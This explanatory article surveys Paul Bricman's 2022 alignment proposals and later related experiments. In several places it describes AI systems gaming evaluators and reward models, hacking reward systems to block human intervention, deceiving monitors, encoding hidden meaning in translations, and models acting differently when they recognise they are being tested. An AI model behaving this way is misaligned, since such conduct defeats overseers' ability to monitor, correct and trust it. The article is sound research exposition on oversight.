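# Paul Bricman's work on AI alignment and evaluation

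## Who Paul Bricman is and what he set out to solve

Paul Bricman is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. His main works are "Hypothesis Subspace", a 2022 sequence of posts about training AI systems when nobody can fully specify the desired values, and the hashmark, a benchmark that tests models on dangerous knowledge without revealing the answers. After writing the posts, he founded Straumli, where he published the hashmark protocol. He also founded Noema Research.

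### From note-taking tools to alignment

Bricman's earlier projects were open-source programs for people who read and take notes a lot. Autocards generates flashcards from documents. It dates to February 2021, according to the *autocards* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source code. Dual is "a skilled virtual assistant" for the note-taking program Obsidian, according to Ecosyste.ms' *dual-obsidian-client* entry. Users can ask it in ordinary sentences to find a note or answer a question.

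The most ambitious of the tools was the *conceptarium*, which Bricman describes on his website as a store for thoughts that needs no titles, tags or links. The user saves a short text or an image, and a machine-learning model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as coordinates. Notes with similar meanings end up near each other even if they share no words. The program also records when each note was created and gives it an "activation" value, an idea Bricman took from ACT-R, a psychological theory of memory. Activation starts high, stays high if the user keeps searching for similar things, and otherwise decays. The user can then ask for relevant notes with low activation, which are roughly the ones they have forgotten.

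Two other tools read from the conceptarium. The *lexiscore* rates articles, feeds and e-books by how much the user would learn from them, and treats the conceptarium as a record of what the user already knows. The ideoscope, from September 2021, computes statistics about the user's thinking, such as the rate of new ideas and the range of subjects they cover. Ecosyste.ms' *Ideoscope* entry reproduces Bricman's advice to use a conceptarium regularly for about two months before expecting informative numbers.

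As an undergraduate, Bricman had also tried cognitive modelling and expert systems (programs that reason from explicit rules). In *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios* (2022), he credited the "bitter lessons" of that work for his view that the most likely AI disasters involve ordinary machine learning rather than exotic brain-like designs or idealised agents. He added that his model of the risks was still very immature. The tools seem to have influenced his alignment work too, since he continued to treat a model's internal numbers as something one could measure, compare and steer.

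### Refine

Bricman wrote his 2022 proposals at Refine, a three-month programme that Conjecture hosted from August to October that year. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded Conjecture, a London startup, to scale up alignment research, according to *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. Adam Shimi, one of its early researchers, came up with Refine and mentored the participants.

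Shimi thought the field had too few different ideas, for reasons he gave in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Existing programmes mostly put newcomers under established researchers, and they absorbed their mentors' way of seeing the problem. He thought many candidates wrongly believed they first had to know all the literature or master mathematics and philosophy. People who started alone got almost no feedback. Refine would instead look for resourceful people with unusual ideas, pay them a stipend, and have a generalist criticise what they came up with.

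The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Bricman. They planned to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can make progress on a problem like alignment. For the next ten weeks, they would repeat a cycle in which a participant proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with Shimi, and then either developed it further or wrote it up and moved on to another. That cycle probably explains why Bricman produced so many proposals so quickly, and why he spends so long on objections to his own ideas.

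In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the programme zero out of five against its target of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these did not depart radically from established approaches. One was still developing theirs, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi did not say which participant was which. He blamed advertising that reached only effective-altruist and rationalist circles, selection that gave too little weight to the right traits, and a curriculum that should have started by finding flaws in participants' models of the problem. He planned no new cohort. He had also come to doubt the target itself, because training people to find new directions leaves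 the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else.

Shimi's score of zero is harsher than the rest of his account. Participants had published around 25 posts and all said they would highly recommend the programme, and he expected most if not all of them to make relevant contributions. He was scoring the novelty of whole research agendas, so the zero is weak evidence about whether any particular proposal of Bricman's would work.

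### Evaluators, gaming and True Names

Most of those proposals respond to a weakness in how developers train AI models. Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes good recipes. It has no formula for a good recipe, so it shows people pairs of recipes and asks which they prefer. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the assistant to write recipes that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant is the agent, and the reward model is the evaluator, the component that scores the agent's behaviour and so supplies its training objective.

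But the people who compared the recipes only read them and didn't cook them. The reward model has therefore learned what reads well, and the assistant will learn that an appetizing description and a short cooking time raise the score, whether or not the chicken comes out raw. This is gaming, which means scoring well with the evaluator without doing what people want. The assistant can do this without intending to.

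A fixed evaluator is especially vulnerable because its mistakes stay the same while training keeps searching for outputs that score higher. The highest scores may go to the outputs it misjudges most, and a more capable agent searches more thoroughly. In an exchange in *All of Paul Bricman's Comments + Replies*, Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Bricman's posts, wrote that what makes a person press a Like button is easy to measure, but an AI has to infer what the person prefers through a model of people, and not just any model will do. Bricman divided the problem into aligning the agent with the evaluator and aligning the evaluator with people. He thought people know how to do the first because the evaluator runs on a computer, and he proposed only to attempt the second.

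An evaluator with no mistakes to exploit would solve the problem. Alignment researchers use the term True Name for an exact specification of a concept that holds up under strong optimization. For example, a circle is the set of points in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre, and no amount of searching will find a shape that meets this definition but is not a circle. By contrast, the description "looks round" also fits shapes that are not circles. Nobody has a True Name for a good recipe, let alone for human values, and in 2022 Bricman asked how to train powerful systems without one.

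### Two proposals against one scenario

In *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios*, written after his first week of iterating on ideas at Refine, Bricman tried to compare alignment proposals on stories of AI catastrophe, much as machine-learning researchers compare methods on shared benchmarks. A proposal scores well if it lowers the estimated probability of extinction compared with minimal safety efforts. Because a proposal tuned to one story might fail in others, he suggested using a collection of scenarios, each representing a broad class of failure such as deception. He admitted that the score would be a messy guess that depends on the rater's imagination, but thought it could still show which ideas deserved more work.

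For this first trial he used a single scenario from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do science using a screen, mouse and keyboard. Alex first learns by imitating people, but its main training signal is human feedback on diverse tasks. It looks safe in the lab, so Magma connects it to the internet, where Alex gets into a position to secure high reward permanently, for instance by hacking the reward system and stopping people from intervening. For each of two proposals, Bricman asked how Magma would apply it, how Alex might get round it, and how Magma could then respond.

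**Latent resonators** are mathematical filters that amplify or dampen patterns in how a model's internal state changes from moment to moment. Magma would have Alex solve the same problems many times in different ways, choosing problems that it can solve with or without deception. Keeping only the patterns common to every run (a logical AND) would discard deception if it occurred in some runs and not in others. Alex might respond by deceiving every time. Magma could turn that around with tests that strongly tempt Alex to deceive, so that deception is the pattern the runs share, and then invert the filter. With D1 to Dn as the patterns from n deceptive runs, the filter is

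NOT (D1 AND D2 AND … AND Dn).

Engineers would insert this filter at several points in the model, or else reward Alex for keeping its internal patterns in line with it.

This approach works only if deception is one recognisable pattern, and Bricman wondered how sharply defined such patterns are. Alex might learn a separate style of deception for each topic, with no common pattern to isolate. Magma would then have to find and block every style, with NOT (F1 OR F2 OR …). Alex might also keep its deceptive plans out of its internal state by writing them in a document, but it would still have to read and act on them, and Bricman expected the filter to catch them at that point. Removing deception might damage general skills that overlap with it. He had few ideas for stopping Alex from hacking the filters, beyond provoking hacking in security contests and trying to filter that out too.

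**Deontic arrays** add a term to the model's training objective and leave its internals alone. People write a large charter of moral principles in plain language, restating each one many times and allowing some contradictions. Software then writes an anti-charter that negates every principle. A model that handles both text and actions estimates whether the charter's principles follow more plausibly from Alex's actions than their negations do, and this estimate becomes a reward. To find gaps, engineers temporarily delete part of the charter in a sealed test environment and check whether the remaining principles still keep Alex from violating the deleted ones. Where they don't, automated attacks probe the weak spot and the system adds principles to cover it.

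Bricman had the most trouble choosing a judge. If Alex judges itself, it can learn to find the charter's principles plausible whatever it has done. A past copy of Alex lacks that bias at first, but Alex could corrupt its present self, expecting that self to be the judge later. A separate, frozen model is harder to corrupt, but Alex could still look for actions that the judge wrongly rates as extremely moral, which is the recipe-writer's problem again with a moral charter in place of taste. Bricman would use further automated attacks to remove such blind spots, but conceded that this might not be enough.

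He also worried that a huge reward from human feedback could outweigh a poor moral score. One remedy is to cap both. Another is to combine them with a geometric mean, which pulls the total towards the lower score. For scores of 100 and 1, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is 50.5. But this would also reduce the influence of people who had good reason to overrule the charter. The charter also mostly locks in the values of whoever wrote it. Bricman gave what he called a lazy reply, that humanity should survive first and deliberate later, but he doubted that anyone could meaningfully alter a very powerful system afterwards.

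He gave neither proposal a score and named no winner. He valued the exercise because it forced him to think through how each proposal would be applied, and he noted that nobody could test the real thing. It is hard to call the exercise a success as a benchmark, because it had one scenario and one rater, who was also the advocate. It worked better as a way of finding objections, and the objection about judges matters most for his later proposals.

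### "Hypothesis Subspace"

"A living collection of alignment proposals" is how Bricman, in *Hypothesis Subspace*, introduces the sequence. On the forum LessWrong it has seven posts, in this order:

1. "Oversight Leagues: The Training Game as a Feature"
2. "Ideological Inference Engines: Making Deontology Differentiable"
3. "Representational Tethers: Tying AI Latents To Human Ones"
4. "Interlude: But Who Optimizes The Optimizer?"
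5. "(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers"
6. "Boolean Primitives for Coupled Optimizers"
7. "Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice"

These proposals all seek a training process that leads to a good outcome even though nobody can give it a True Name for human values at the start. In an oversight league, agent and evaluator train against each other, so the evaluator is no longer a fixed target. An ideological inference engine expands a written statement of values and scores behaviour against it, much as a deontic array does with its charter. Representational tethers would make a model's latents, its internal numerical representations, translatable into human concepts and back. The later posts cover more general questions about how processes that improve one another behave and which kinds of solution training tends to favour.

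## Oversight leagues and the question of where they lead

In an oversight league, the evaluator also gets extra training to keep it ahead of the agent it trains against. Bricman bases the scheme on five assumptions, with his names for them in brackets:

1. Nobody will find a True Name for human values before very powerful AI arrives, so any evaluator will be an approximation ("AGI Hard, Human Values Harder").
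2. A capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator. An agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game that one too ("Linear Capability Ordering"). An evaluator's capability here means its ability to resist gaming.
3. People cannot keep improving as evaluators at whatever rate the agent requires ("Humans Are Not True Gamers").
4. An agent can learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, but only if the gap is fairly small ("Zone of Proximal Development").
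5. Even a small lead for the agent is catastrophic, because it can use the opening to gain a lasting advantage without the evaluator noticing ("Point of No Return").

Bricman argues in words, but a line of notation makes the conclusion easier to see. Let A(t) and E(t) be the capabilities of the agent and the evaluator at time t, and let d be the largest gap across which the agent can still learn. Then the assumptions require, at every moment of training,

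0 ≤ E(t) − A(t) ≤ d.

A fixed evaluator violates the left-hand side once the agent has improved enough, and human overseers eventually do too. Bricman concludes that the evaluator must be automated and must improve at least as fast as the agent, though an evaluator that is already ahead could improve more slowly for a while, but not indefinitely.

Many others share the third assumption. In *automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Bricman supports the fourth with the example of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that makes, say, fake photographs with a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. One of the two is always somewhat ahead, yet training sometimes works. He admits GANs are notoriously difficult to train.

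### One round of training

Bricman lists five learning signals. He took two of them from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a league where some players existed only to find weaknesses in others.

| Signal | Player trained | What it trains on | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present exploitation | Both | The opponent's latest version | AlphaStar's "main exploiters" |
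| Past exploitation | Both | A mixture of the opponent's earlier versions | AlphaStar's "league exploiters" |
| Future exploitation | Evaluator | Simulated future versions of the agent | Unrolled GANs, whose training looks several updates ahead |
| Adversarial robustness | Mainly the evaluator | Inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors | Work on fooling image classifiers |
| Contrastive dreaming | Mainly the evaluator | Inputs built to get the highest possible score | DeepDream, which exaggerates whatever an image classifier detects |

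Suppose the agent summarises scientific articles, and people have supplied 1,000 summaries they like. The evaluator reads an article and a summary, then scores the summary. The agent has recently learned to use confident wording, which scores well even when the article's evidence is weak. Present exploitation pushes the agent further in that direction. It also trains the evaluator, using the human summaries as positive examples and the agent's newest summaries as negative ones, so the evaluator learns to mark down confidence that the article doesn't support.

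Both players also face saved earlier versions of their opponents. For example, the agent may once have copied the article's opening sentences. An evaluator that saw only recent summaries might forget this trick, and the agent could then return to it.

As an example of future exploitation, the evaluator's next update might mostly penalise the word "proves". A simulation of the next few rounds, in a sealed environment, would show the agent switching to "establishes". Because every step of the simulation is differentiable, the software can calculate how a small change to the planned update would affect the later result, then choose an update that is harder for the agent to sidestep.

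The evaluator then gets its extra training. For adversarial robustness, software searches for edits that change a summary's score but not its meaning, such as replacing a comma with a semicolon, and trains the evaluator to ignore them. Contrastive dreaming allows much larger changes. The software repeatedly rewrites a summary to raise its score, until it consists of phrases like "landmark, rigorous and definitive" and barely mentions the article. The resulting text becomes a negative example, and the next round begins. DeepDream similarly alters pictures to increase their "dogginess" until they look nothing like real dogs.

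Contrastive dreaming assumes that the top-scoring text is bad. This is probably true at first, but the summary that a good evaluator scores highest might be excellent, and the league would then train the evaluator to reject it. The agent's ordinary summaries have the same problem, because they count as negative examples however good they are. This is fine in a GAN, because the generator is only supposed to match the real examples. Bricman suggests that the evaluator could estimate "humanness or human desirability", but these are different targets. A league that rewarded humanness would give the agent little incentive to write better summaries than people do.

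Bricman raises several objections himself. The two players might collude, with the evaluator handing out inflated scores. He replies that the game is zero-sum, because the evaluator's objective depends on accuracy, so inflated scores would count against it. He considers the game lost if the agent can simulate the evaluator internally and exploit it, and the extra training is meant to prevent that. An agent that understood its situation might also manipulate its own training updates, including those in the simulated future rounds, but he thinks it unlikely that an agent could do so without alerting the evaluator.

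He also calls the burden of the scheme negligible because it doesn't cap the agent's abilities. That seems optimistic. He concedes that the evaluator needs a lot of resources, and future exploitation requires simulating several rounds of training to make one update.

### Objections from the comments

Bricman's readers mostly asked whether the league would lead to a good outcome. In a comment that Bricman quoted, "Adam", almost certainly his Refine mentor Adam Shimi, objected that the process might have many different end points, all consistent with the initial examples, and that Bricman had no clear argument for why it would reach one that people want. For example, the 1,000 summaries might all be accurate, calm in tone and under 200 words. They would then fit an evaluator that checks accuracy as well as one that checks for a calm tone and a low word count.

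Charlie Steiner suggested that the league might train a capable agent that is "hyperspecialized on some particularly legible goal", meaning one that is easy to measure. He also asked how the evaluator would learn about people. Bricman answered that it wouldn't interact with them at all, which he called a shortcoming "in most ways". It would learn from a fixed set of human examples and a growing pool of the agent's failures. He considered having the system ask people for more positive examples, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an AI is uncertain about a person's goals and learns about them through interaction.

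Bricman argued for the league on the grounds that the agent can supply endless examples of what people do not want, each subtler than the last. But he was not sure this pressure would force the evaluator "all the way to accurate human preferences". He saw GANs as mixed evidence, since they get close to distributions that nobody can write down, but their images still contain artifacts. He also didn't know whether they do better than models trained on the positive examples alone, and without that comparison GANs provide little evidence about whether the contest itself helps.

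Another commenter asked whether such proposals merely replace the problem of aligning one system with that of aligning a two-part system. Bricman replied with the two-part division described earlier, in which the examples serve to align the evaluator with people. This is a fair but partial answer, because the hard part is now aligning the evaluator, where Adam's objection applies. Aligning the agent with the evaluator may not be so easy either, because an agent can score well throughout training without having learned to pursue what the evaluator rewards.

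The same commenter attacked the second assumption, that all players can be ranked on one scale. In the commenter's counterexample, an agent A can game a strong evaluator E. The only rule of a feeble evaluator e is to reject anything from an agent whose source code is identical to A's. Almost every agent can game e, but A cannot. So A beats E and e beats A, yet E is far better than e by any ordinary standard. As with rock, paper and scissors, no single ranking fits these results.

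Bricman agreed that this was probably his most fragile assumption, though he wondered whether a league would ever produce an evaluator like e. He had already considered players with uneven skills in the post, and accepted that it might then be hard to keep the evaluator ahead everywhere. An evaluator could be excellent on medical articles and easy to fool on economics. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight games by giving each player separate ratings for general ability and for skill at the particular game. In StarCraft, one strategy can also beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. This is one reason AlphaStar needed a league of varied opponents. Bricman borrowed the league but justified it with a single ranking, and the scheme might be easier to defend without one. It would then have to meet a demanding requirement, that the inequality above hold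 separately for every kind of task.

### Who improves the trainer?

About two weeks later, in *Interlude* (2022), Bricman placed his proposals in a stack of optimizers, each improving the one below. At the bottom is the world, or some part of it, such as a page of text. A model changes the world, a trainer improves the model, and a trainer² improves the trainer. People design whatever is at the top of the technical stack. In the example, the summariser is the model, the process that adjusts it to get higher scores is the trainer, and the league, which keeps changing how it is scored, is the trainer². Ideological inference engines and representational tethers are other kinds of trainer².

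If people had a True Name for human values, they could simply build it into the trainer. Without one, they can build something that improves the trainer, and the result might be better than any trainer they could have designed directly. Bricman compared this to GPT-3, whose parameters nobody could have chosen by hand. But people still have to design the trainer². Bricman wrote that the problem "is pushed one step upwards" and credited a comment by "Charlie" with pointing this out. He thought the next research question for leagues was how to get people to supply useful positive examples to balance the growing number of negative ones.

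He also considered adding a loop in which AI helps people become better at designing AI. He saw a risk that the system might change people in ways they would not have endorsed beforehand, for example by making them reliably reward it.

### Testing a league for stability

In *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* (2022), Bricman asked how anyone could judge a trainer² without knowing the right answer. He borrowed the ideas of stability and structural stability from the mathematics of changing systems. A state is stable if a small push does not make the system leave it for good. Earth's orbit is stable under the impact of a tiny asteroid, while a pencil balanced on its tip falls over in a breeze. Bricman extended the term to processes that reach the same kind of result from any plausible starting point. Structural stability concerns changes to the process itself. The laws of physics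 are structurally stable in this respect if slightly different physical constants would still give planets orbiting stars.

A stable league would produce much the same evaluator if the human summaries were somewhat different, and a structurally stable one would do so if its design changed slightly, for example by using a different mix of past opponents.

To measure the first property, Bricman suggests bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique. A researcher would draw 1,000 summaries at random from the 1,000 human ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some would appear several times, and about 37% would not appear at all. The researcher would repeat this, for example, 20 times and run a full league on each set to get 20 evaluators. They would then train a summariser against each evaluator, give the summarisers the same article and compare what they write.

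One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability distributions P and Q over possible outputs x, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

If one summariser mentions a drug's side effects with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the divergence for that choice is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Identical summarisers would score 0. This result covers only one article, and the two might disagree much more on an untested one. Bricman's rough idea was to search for the input on which two models differ most, much as contrastive dreaming searches for the highest score, and perhaps to prove an upper limit on the difference.

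The results could also show where people should spend their effort. For example, if the evaluators diverge whenever a sample contains few summaries of medical trials, people should write more such summaries.

However, 20 evaluators can agree and all be wrong. A league that always ends up rewarding a calm tone would pass the test. Resampling also cannot reveal a gap in the whole pool, since an article type missing from all 1,000 summaries will be missing from every sample. Bricman recognised that consistent results are not necessarily good, and claimed only that stability might make alignment slightly more likely. He argued that human values seem fairly stable across times and places, while distorted versions of them would differ from one another and so be less likely to lead many starting points to the same outcome.

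A league's stability might be only weak evidence that it leads to aligned models. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidate leagues lead to aligned models, and that 80% of those leagues are stable, compared with 60% of the others. The probability that a stable league leads to aligned models is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%, up from 10%. Even this gain depends on bad outcomes being less stable. In *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (2022), Bricman gave a reason to doubt that they are: acquiring resources helps with many different goals. Quite different bad systems could therefore converge on the same behaviour.

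He also worried about value lock-in. People may want their values to change as they learn more, but a very stable process could keep returning to the old ones. And a system built to resist disturbance would be hard to correct after deployment.

Stability concerns where training ends up, but if the fifth assumption holds, a single bad moment along the way could also be enough for the agent. Ariq (2026), in *Pseudospectral Bounds for Transient Amplification in Coupled Gradient Descent*, studies training in which one set of parameters depends on another, as in GANs. For one class of these systems, errors can grow by an arbitrarily large factor before the system settles down.

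A toy calculation shows how. Let the evaluator's error e and the agent's error a each shrink by 10% per round, but let ten times the evaluator's error leak into the agent's:

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) and a(t+1) = 0.9 a(t) + 10 e(t).

If e starts at 1 and a at 0, the agent's error climbs to about 39 by the ninth round, then falls to about 0.03 by the hundredth. A test that compared only the final results would miss the spike.

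The last two posts in the sequence are shorter additions to this framework. "Boolean Primitives for Coupled Optimizers" explores Boolean operations, which include AND, OR and NOT, in the same setting. "Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice" lists ways to bias training towards particular kinds of solution, including simple, fast and stable ones, and how each can fail.

### Experiments with opponents and monitors

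The nearest recent experiments each cover only part of a league. One tested past exploitation on tic-tac-toe, with a neural network for each side. Networks that trained only against the current opponent were unstable and performed worst. In another setup, each network trained to raise its average score against four opponents drawn from the saved and current versions. Progress was mostly smooth, with occasional extreme jumps and drops. The best and steadiest results came from training against only the strongest of the four. This supports Bricman's use of past opponents, and suggests that the hardest ones matter more than a representative mixture. However, the experiment only covers tic-tac-toe, where the rules determine who has won. Storing many old versions of a large language model would also be expensive.

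A related experiment with handwritten digits gave a weak judge only a few of an image's 36 patches. When a single player chose both the answer and the patches to convince the judge, the answers reached about 90% of the accuracy of a classifier that saw the whole image. Adding an opponent that chose some of the patches to undermine the answer raised this to about 95%. The judge never improved, so the gain came from the players competing over which patches it saw. A league might get some benefit from a critic even if its evaluator lags behind.

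Results from code-writing agents under a weaker AI monitor are less encouraging. With two different ways of dividing credit among the agents, the true pass rate on training problems rose by 0.15 and 0.13, but on new problems it stayed flat or fell. Late in training, the agents were learning to get high ratings from the monitor, which praised the process and presentation of code that failed every test. When the monitor was wrong, it had almost always overrated plausible code rather than underrated correct code. Negative examples are well suited to fixing that kind of mistake, and software tests could identify them here, but a league for human values would have no such tests.

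One alternative is to train the overseer on questions whose answers software can measure. *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes doing this at scale by treating the model under oversight as an environment and teaching the overseer to predict what happens after someone prompts the model, fine-tunes it or alters its internal activity. Such an overseer could learn from a wide range of data instead of adapting to one opponent's latest strategy. It might become very good at predicting what a model will do, but people would still have to tell it which behaviour they want.

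## Two proposals for connecting AI systems to human values and concepts

In an oversight league, the evaluator stores what it learns about human values in the parameters of a neural network, where people can't read it. An ideological inference engine would store this knowledge as ordinary sentences, and software would keep adding more. Both schemes still require people to trust a procedure to find the right values, which Bricman saw as a shortcoming. With representational tethers, he instead tried to make the agent's own concepts more like human ones.

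### How an ideological inference engine works

Bricman borrowed the engine's three parts from expert systems.

| Part | What it does | Versions Bricman considered |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Holds statements of what people value | A charter of principles, one side of a debate, or a record of people's thoughts |
| Inference algorithm | Extends those statements | A language model that proposes more, with or without a filter, or one that continues the debate |
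| Entailment verifier | Scores behaviour against the statements | A model that handles both text and actions, or one that checks a written description of the behaviour |

Suppose the charter for the article summariser contains the rule "Do not mislead readers about the evidence". A language model might propose three extensions:

- Do not describe a preliminary result as settled.
- Mention any side effect that could change a reader's decision.
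- Never use technical terms.

A natural language inference (NLI) model then prunes these extensions. Such a model estimates whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It might score the original rule's support for the extensions at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.7, the software adds the rules about preliminary results and side effects to the charter and drops the one about technical terms. The next round starts from the longer charter and might add a rule about small trials.

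For example, the agent might write two summaries of a 12-patient drug trial, one calling the drug proven and the other calling the results promising but early. Software describes each draft in a sentence, and the verifier estimates how well the charter supports each description, say 0.1 for "proven" and 0.8 for "promising but early". These scores replace the human feedback in RLHF, so training pushes the agent towards the cautious draft.

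The verifier is the weakest step in this example. NLI models test whether one statement makes another likely to be true, but a rule against misleading readers doesn't make it likely that a particular summary obeyed it. The verifier needs to test whether the charter permits the behaviour. Bricman also considered prompting a general language model as the verifier, and engineers could ask that model this question directly.

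A strict cutoff mostly adds restatements of what the charter already contains, while a loose one lets the language model introduce rules that the writers would reject and that later rounds will build on. If each step independently has a 95% chance of preserving what the writers meant, the chance that their meaning survives ten steps is about 60%.

Bricman meant the engine to correct a main objective, such as getting good human ratings, not replace it. He therefore had to assume that other methods would stop the agent from pursuing that objective at all costs. His only answer to what happens if they don't is a joke: "It was an honor to serve with you, have a nice timeline!"

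### What a growing charter can miss

The engine also assumes that a small charter contains enough information to recover its writers' values, given enough computing power. Bricman compared this to enlarging a low-resolution image. Many different sharp images shrink to the same few pixels, so the software has to choose one. Similarly, a rule against misleading readers fits both the view that they deserve every detail and the view that experts should simplify for them. Language models have learned a lot about people, so Bricman expected their choices to be better than arbitrary ones, but he thought they were unlikely to find exactly the right values. Adam's objection to leagues is much the same.

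Another weakness is that only the charter grows, while the inference algorithm and the verifier stay fixed, including any NLI models inside them. An agent might discover a phrase that the verifier always misclassifies as modesty, and adding rules about modesty wouldn't fix that. Bricman suggested that future versions could train these parts as well, but the parts would then also need protection from gaming, which is the problem that leagues were supposed to solve.

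While writing the post, Bricman also found a contradiction, which he pointed out but did not resolve. If the agent improves quickly, the engine has to keep up, so he proposed concentrating new rules where they matter most for the agent's current behaviour. One way to find gaps is the deletion test from deontic arrays, which checks whether the remaining rules still protect a deleted one. But choosing where to add rules only makes sense if a charter can be, for example, strong on honesty and weak on privacy. This conflicts with the assumption, which the engine shares with the leagues, that a single scale can rank all agents and evaluators.

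An agent might also hack the engine. Bricman noted that the engine can run deterministically, so sealed copies should all produce the same charter, and engineers could detect tampering by comparing short digital fingerprints of the results. But he also pointed out that an agent could evade this check by waiting until it could hack every copy.

### Training on written principles

Developers now train leading models on written principles, though not quite in this way. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The company said that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the constitution. The rankings serve roughly the same purpose as Bricman's verifier.

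However, no separate algorithm keeps adding rules to Anthropic's constitution. The earlier version was a list of principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons behind them and relies on Claude's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic worried that narrow rules could teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of the user's needs. This could happen because the rule is a small seed that fits more than one set of values.

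Explaining the reasons may reduce that ambiguity, but it leaves the agent to extend the principles to new cases. People then lose probably the best feature of Bricman's engine, a list of inferred rules they could read and correct before using it in training.

OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, trains models to reason about a written specification before they act. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported an experiment using a specification against covert rule-breaking and deception. Across their tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, which shows that written principles can change behaviour a lot. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. The improvement in ordinary use may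 therefore be smaller.

### How a representational tether works

A tether adds a round trip to the middle of the agent's processing:

1. The agent processes its input up to a bottleneck, a layer that all of its information has to pass through.
2. A translator converts the latents there into a human representation, which could be brain activity or written text.
3. Another translator converts the result back into latents.
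4. Training penalises information lost on the round trip and translations that look unnatural.
5. Optionally, the returned latents overwrite the originals, and the agent has to finish its task with them.

Training adjusts the agent as well as the translators, so it favours latents that translate well. Bricman took his two measures of quality from machine translation. Adequacy is how much of the meaning the translation preserves, and fluency is how natural it looks to a speaker of the target language.

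He gave no formula, but the following one restates his verbal description. Let h be the original latents, T(h) their human translation and R(T(h)) the latents that come back. Training would minimise

L = L_task + α‖h − R(T(h))‖² + β D(Q‖P).

L_task is the agent's loss on its main job. The second term penalises poor adequacy. The third penalises poor fluency, where Q is the distribution of translations, P is the distribution of real human text or brain activity, and D measures the divergence between them. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts. If the returned latents overwrite the originals, L_task also increases whenever the translation loses something the agent needs.

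Bricman used binary code to show why adequacy isn't enough. A translator could pick two brain states to stand for 0 and 1, then write out 1,000 latents, at 16 bits each, as a sequence of 16,000 states. The other translator could recover every bit, so the adequacy penalty would be practically zero. But human brains don't flip between two states like that, and the sequence would be no easier to understand than the original numbers. Fluency isn't enough either, since a translator could produce natural brain activity that has nothing to do with the latents.

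People couldn't read the resulting recordings even if the translation into brain activity were good. Bricman considered stimulating overseers' brains so that they would experience the translated thoughts, but thought existing equipment was far too crude. He also considered making the latents more like a language, with a limited set of symbols that people, perhaps children especially, could learn. He thought written text was by far the most realistic option, because people can already read and edit it, language models were already good at producing it, and software can search it for problems. He accepted that brain activity would be a better record of human thought than text if data were unlimited, but public brain datasets covered only about 30,000 people, for short periods.

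### Codes, gamed scores and unreadable translations

The translators might use ordinary language as a secret code. In Bricman's example, they swap "red" and "blue" in both directions, so the round trip is perfect even though a red flower is described in fluent English as "a blue flower". Bricman replied that such swaps eventually sound wrong, because people associate red flowers with romance more than blue ones. He thought a code that stayed fluent in every context would nearly amount to a correct translation, and he asked readers for a counterexample. A limited set of latents with known meanings could also help anchor the translators, much as parallel texts do in machine translation.

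The fluency score is easier to game because it comes from a model's estimate of how natural a text is, and a capable agent could find text that the model wrongly rates as natural. Bricman observed that a True Name for natural language would solve this, but finding one is another version of the original problem. He suggested training the fluency model against the agent, as in an oversight league.

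Finally, an honest translation might be too long or too dense to be useful. One second of the agent's processing could take an hour to read, and a shorter translation could be as hard to follow as a modern biochemistry textbook would be to a sixteenth-century scribe. Training could penalise length and specialised vocabulary, but this would restrict the agent to thoughts that people can easily follow, and Bricman expected competitors to be tempted to remove the limits.

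### Experiments that turn latents into text

Researchers have since built something close to the translation part of a tether. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of translators for three Claude models. A "verbalizer" receives the latents from one layer at one token (a word or part of a word) and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A "reconstructor" is trained to recover the latents from the description alone. Researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows exactly what the latents encode, so they check the reconstruction instead, as Anthropic explains in *Natural language autoencoders*.

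The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be representing at the end of each one. Both translators learned from these guesses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty based on KL divergence to help keep them readable. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

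FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the latents).

FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. It was typically 0.3–0.4 after the initial training and reached 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. In early runs without the guesses, some verbalizers gradually began producing garbled text while FVE kept rising, much as one would expect from Bricman's binary example.

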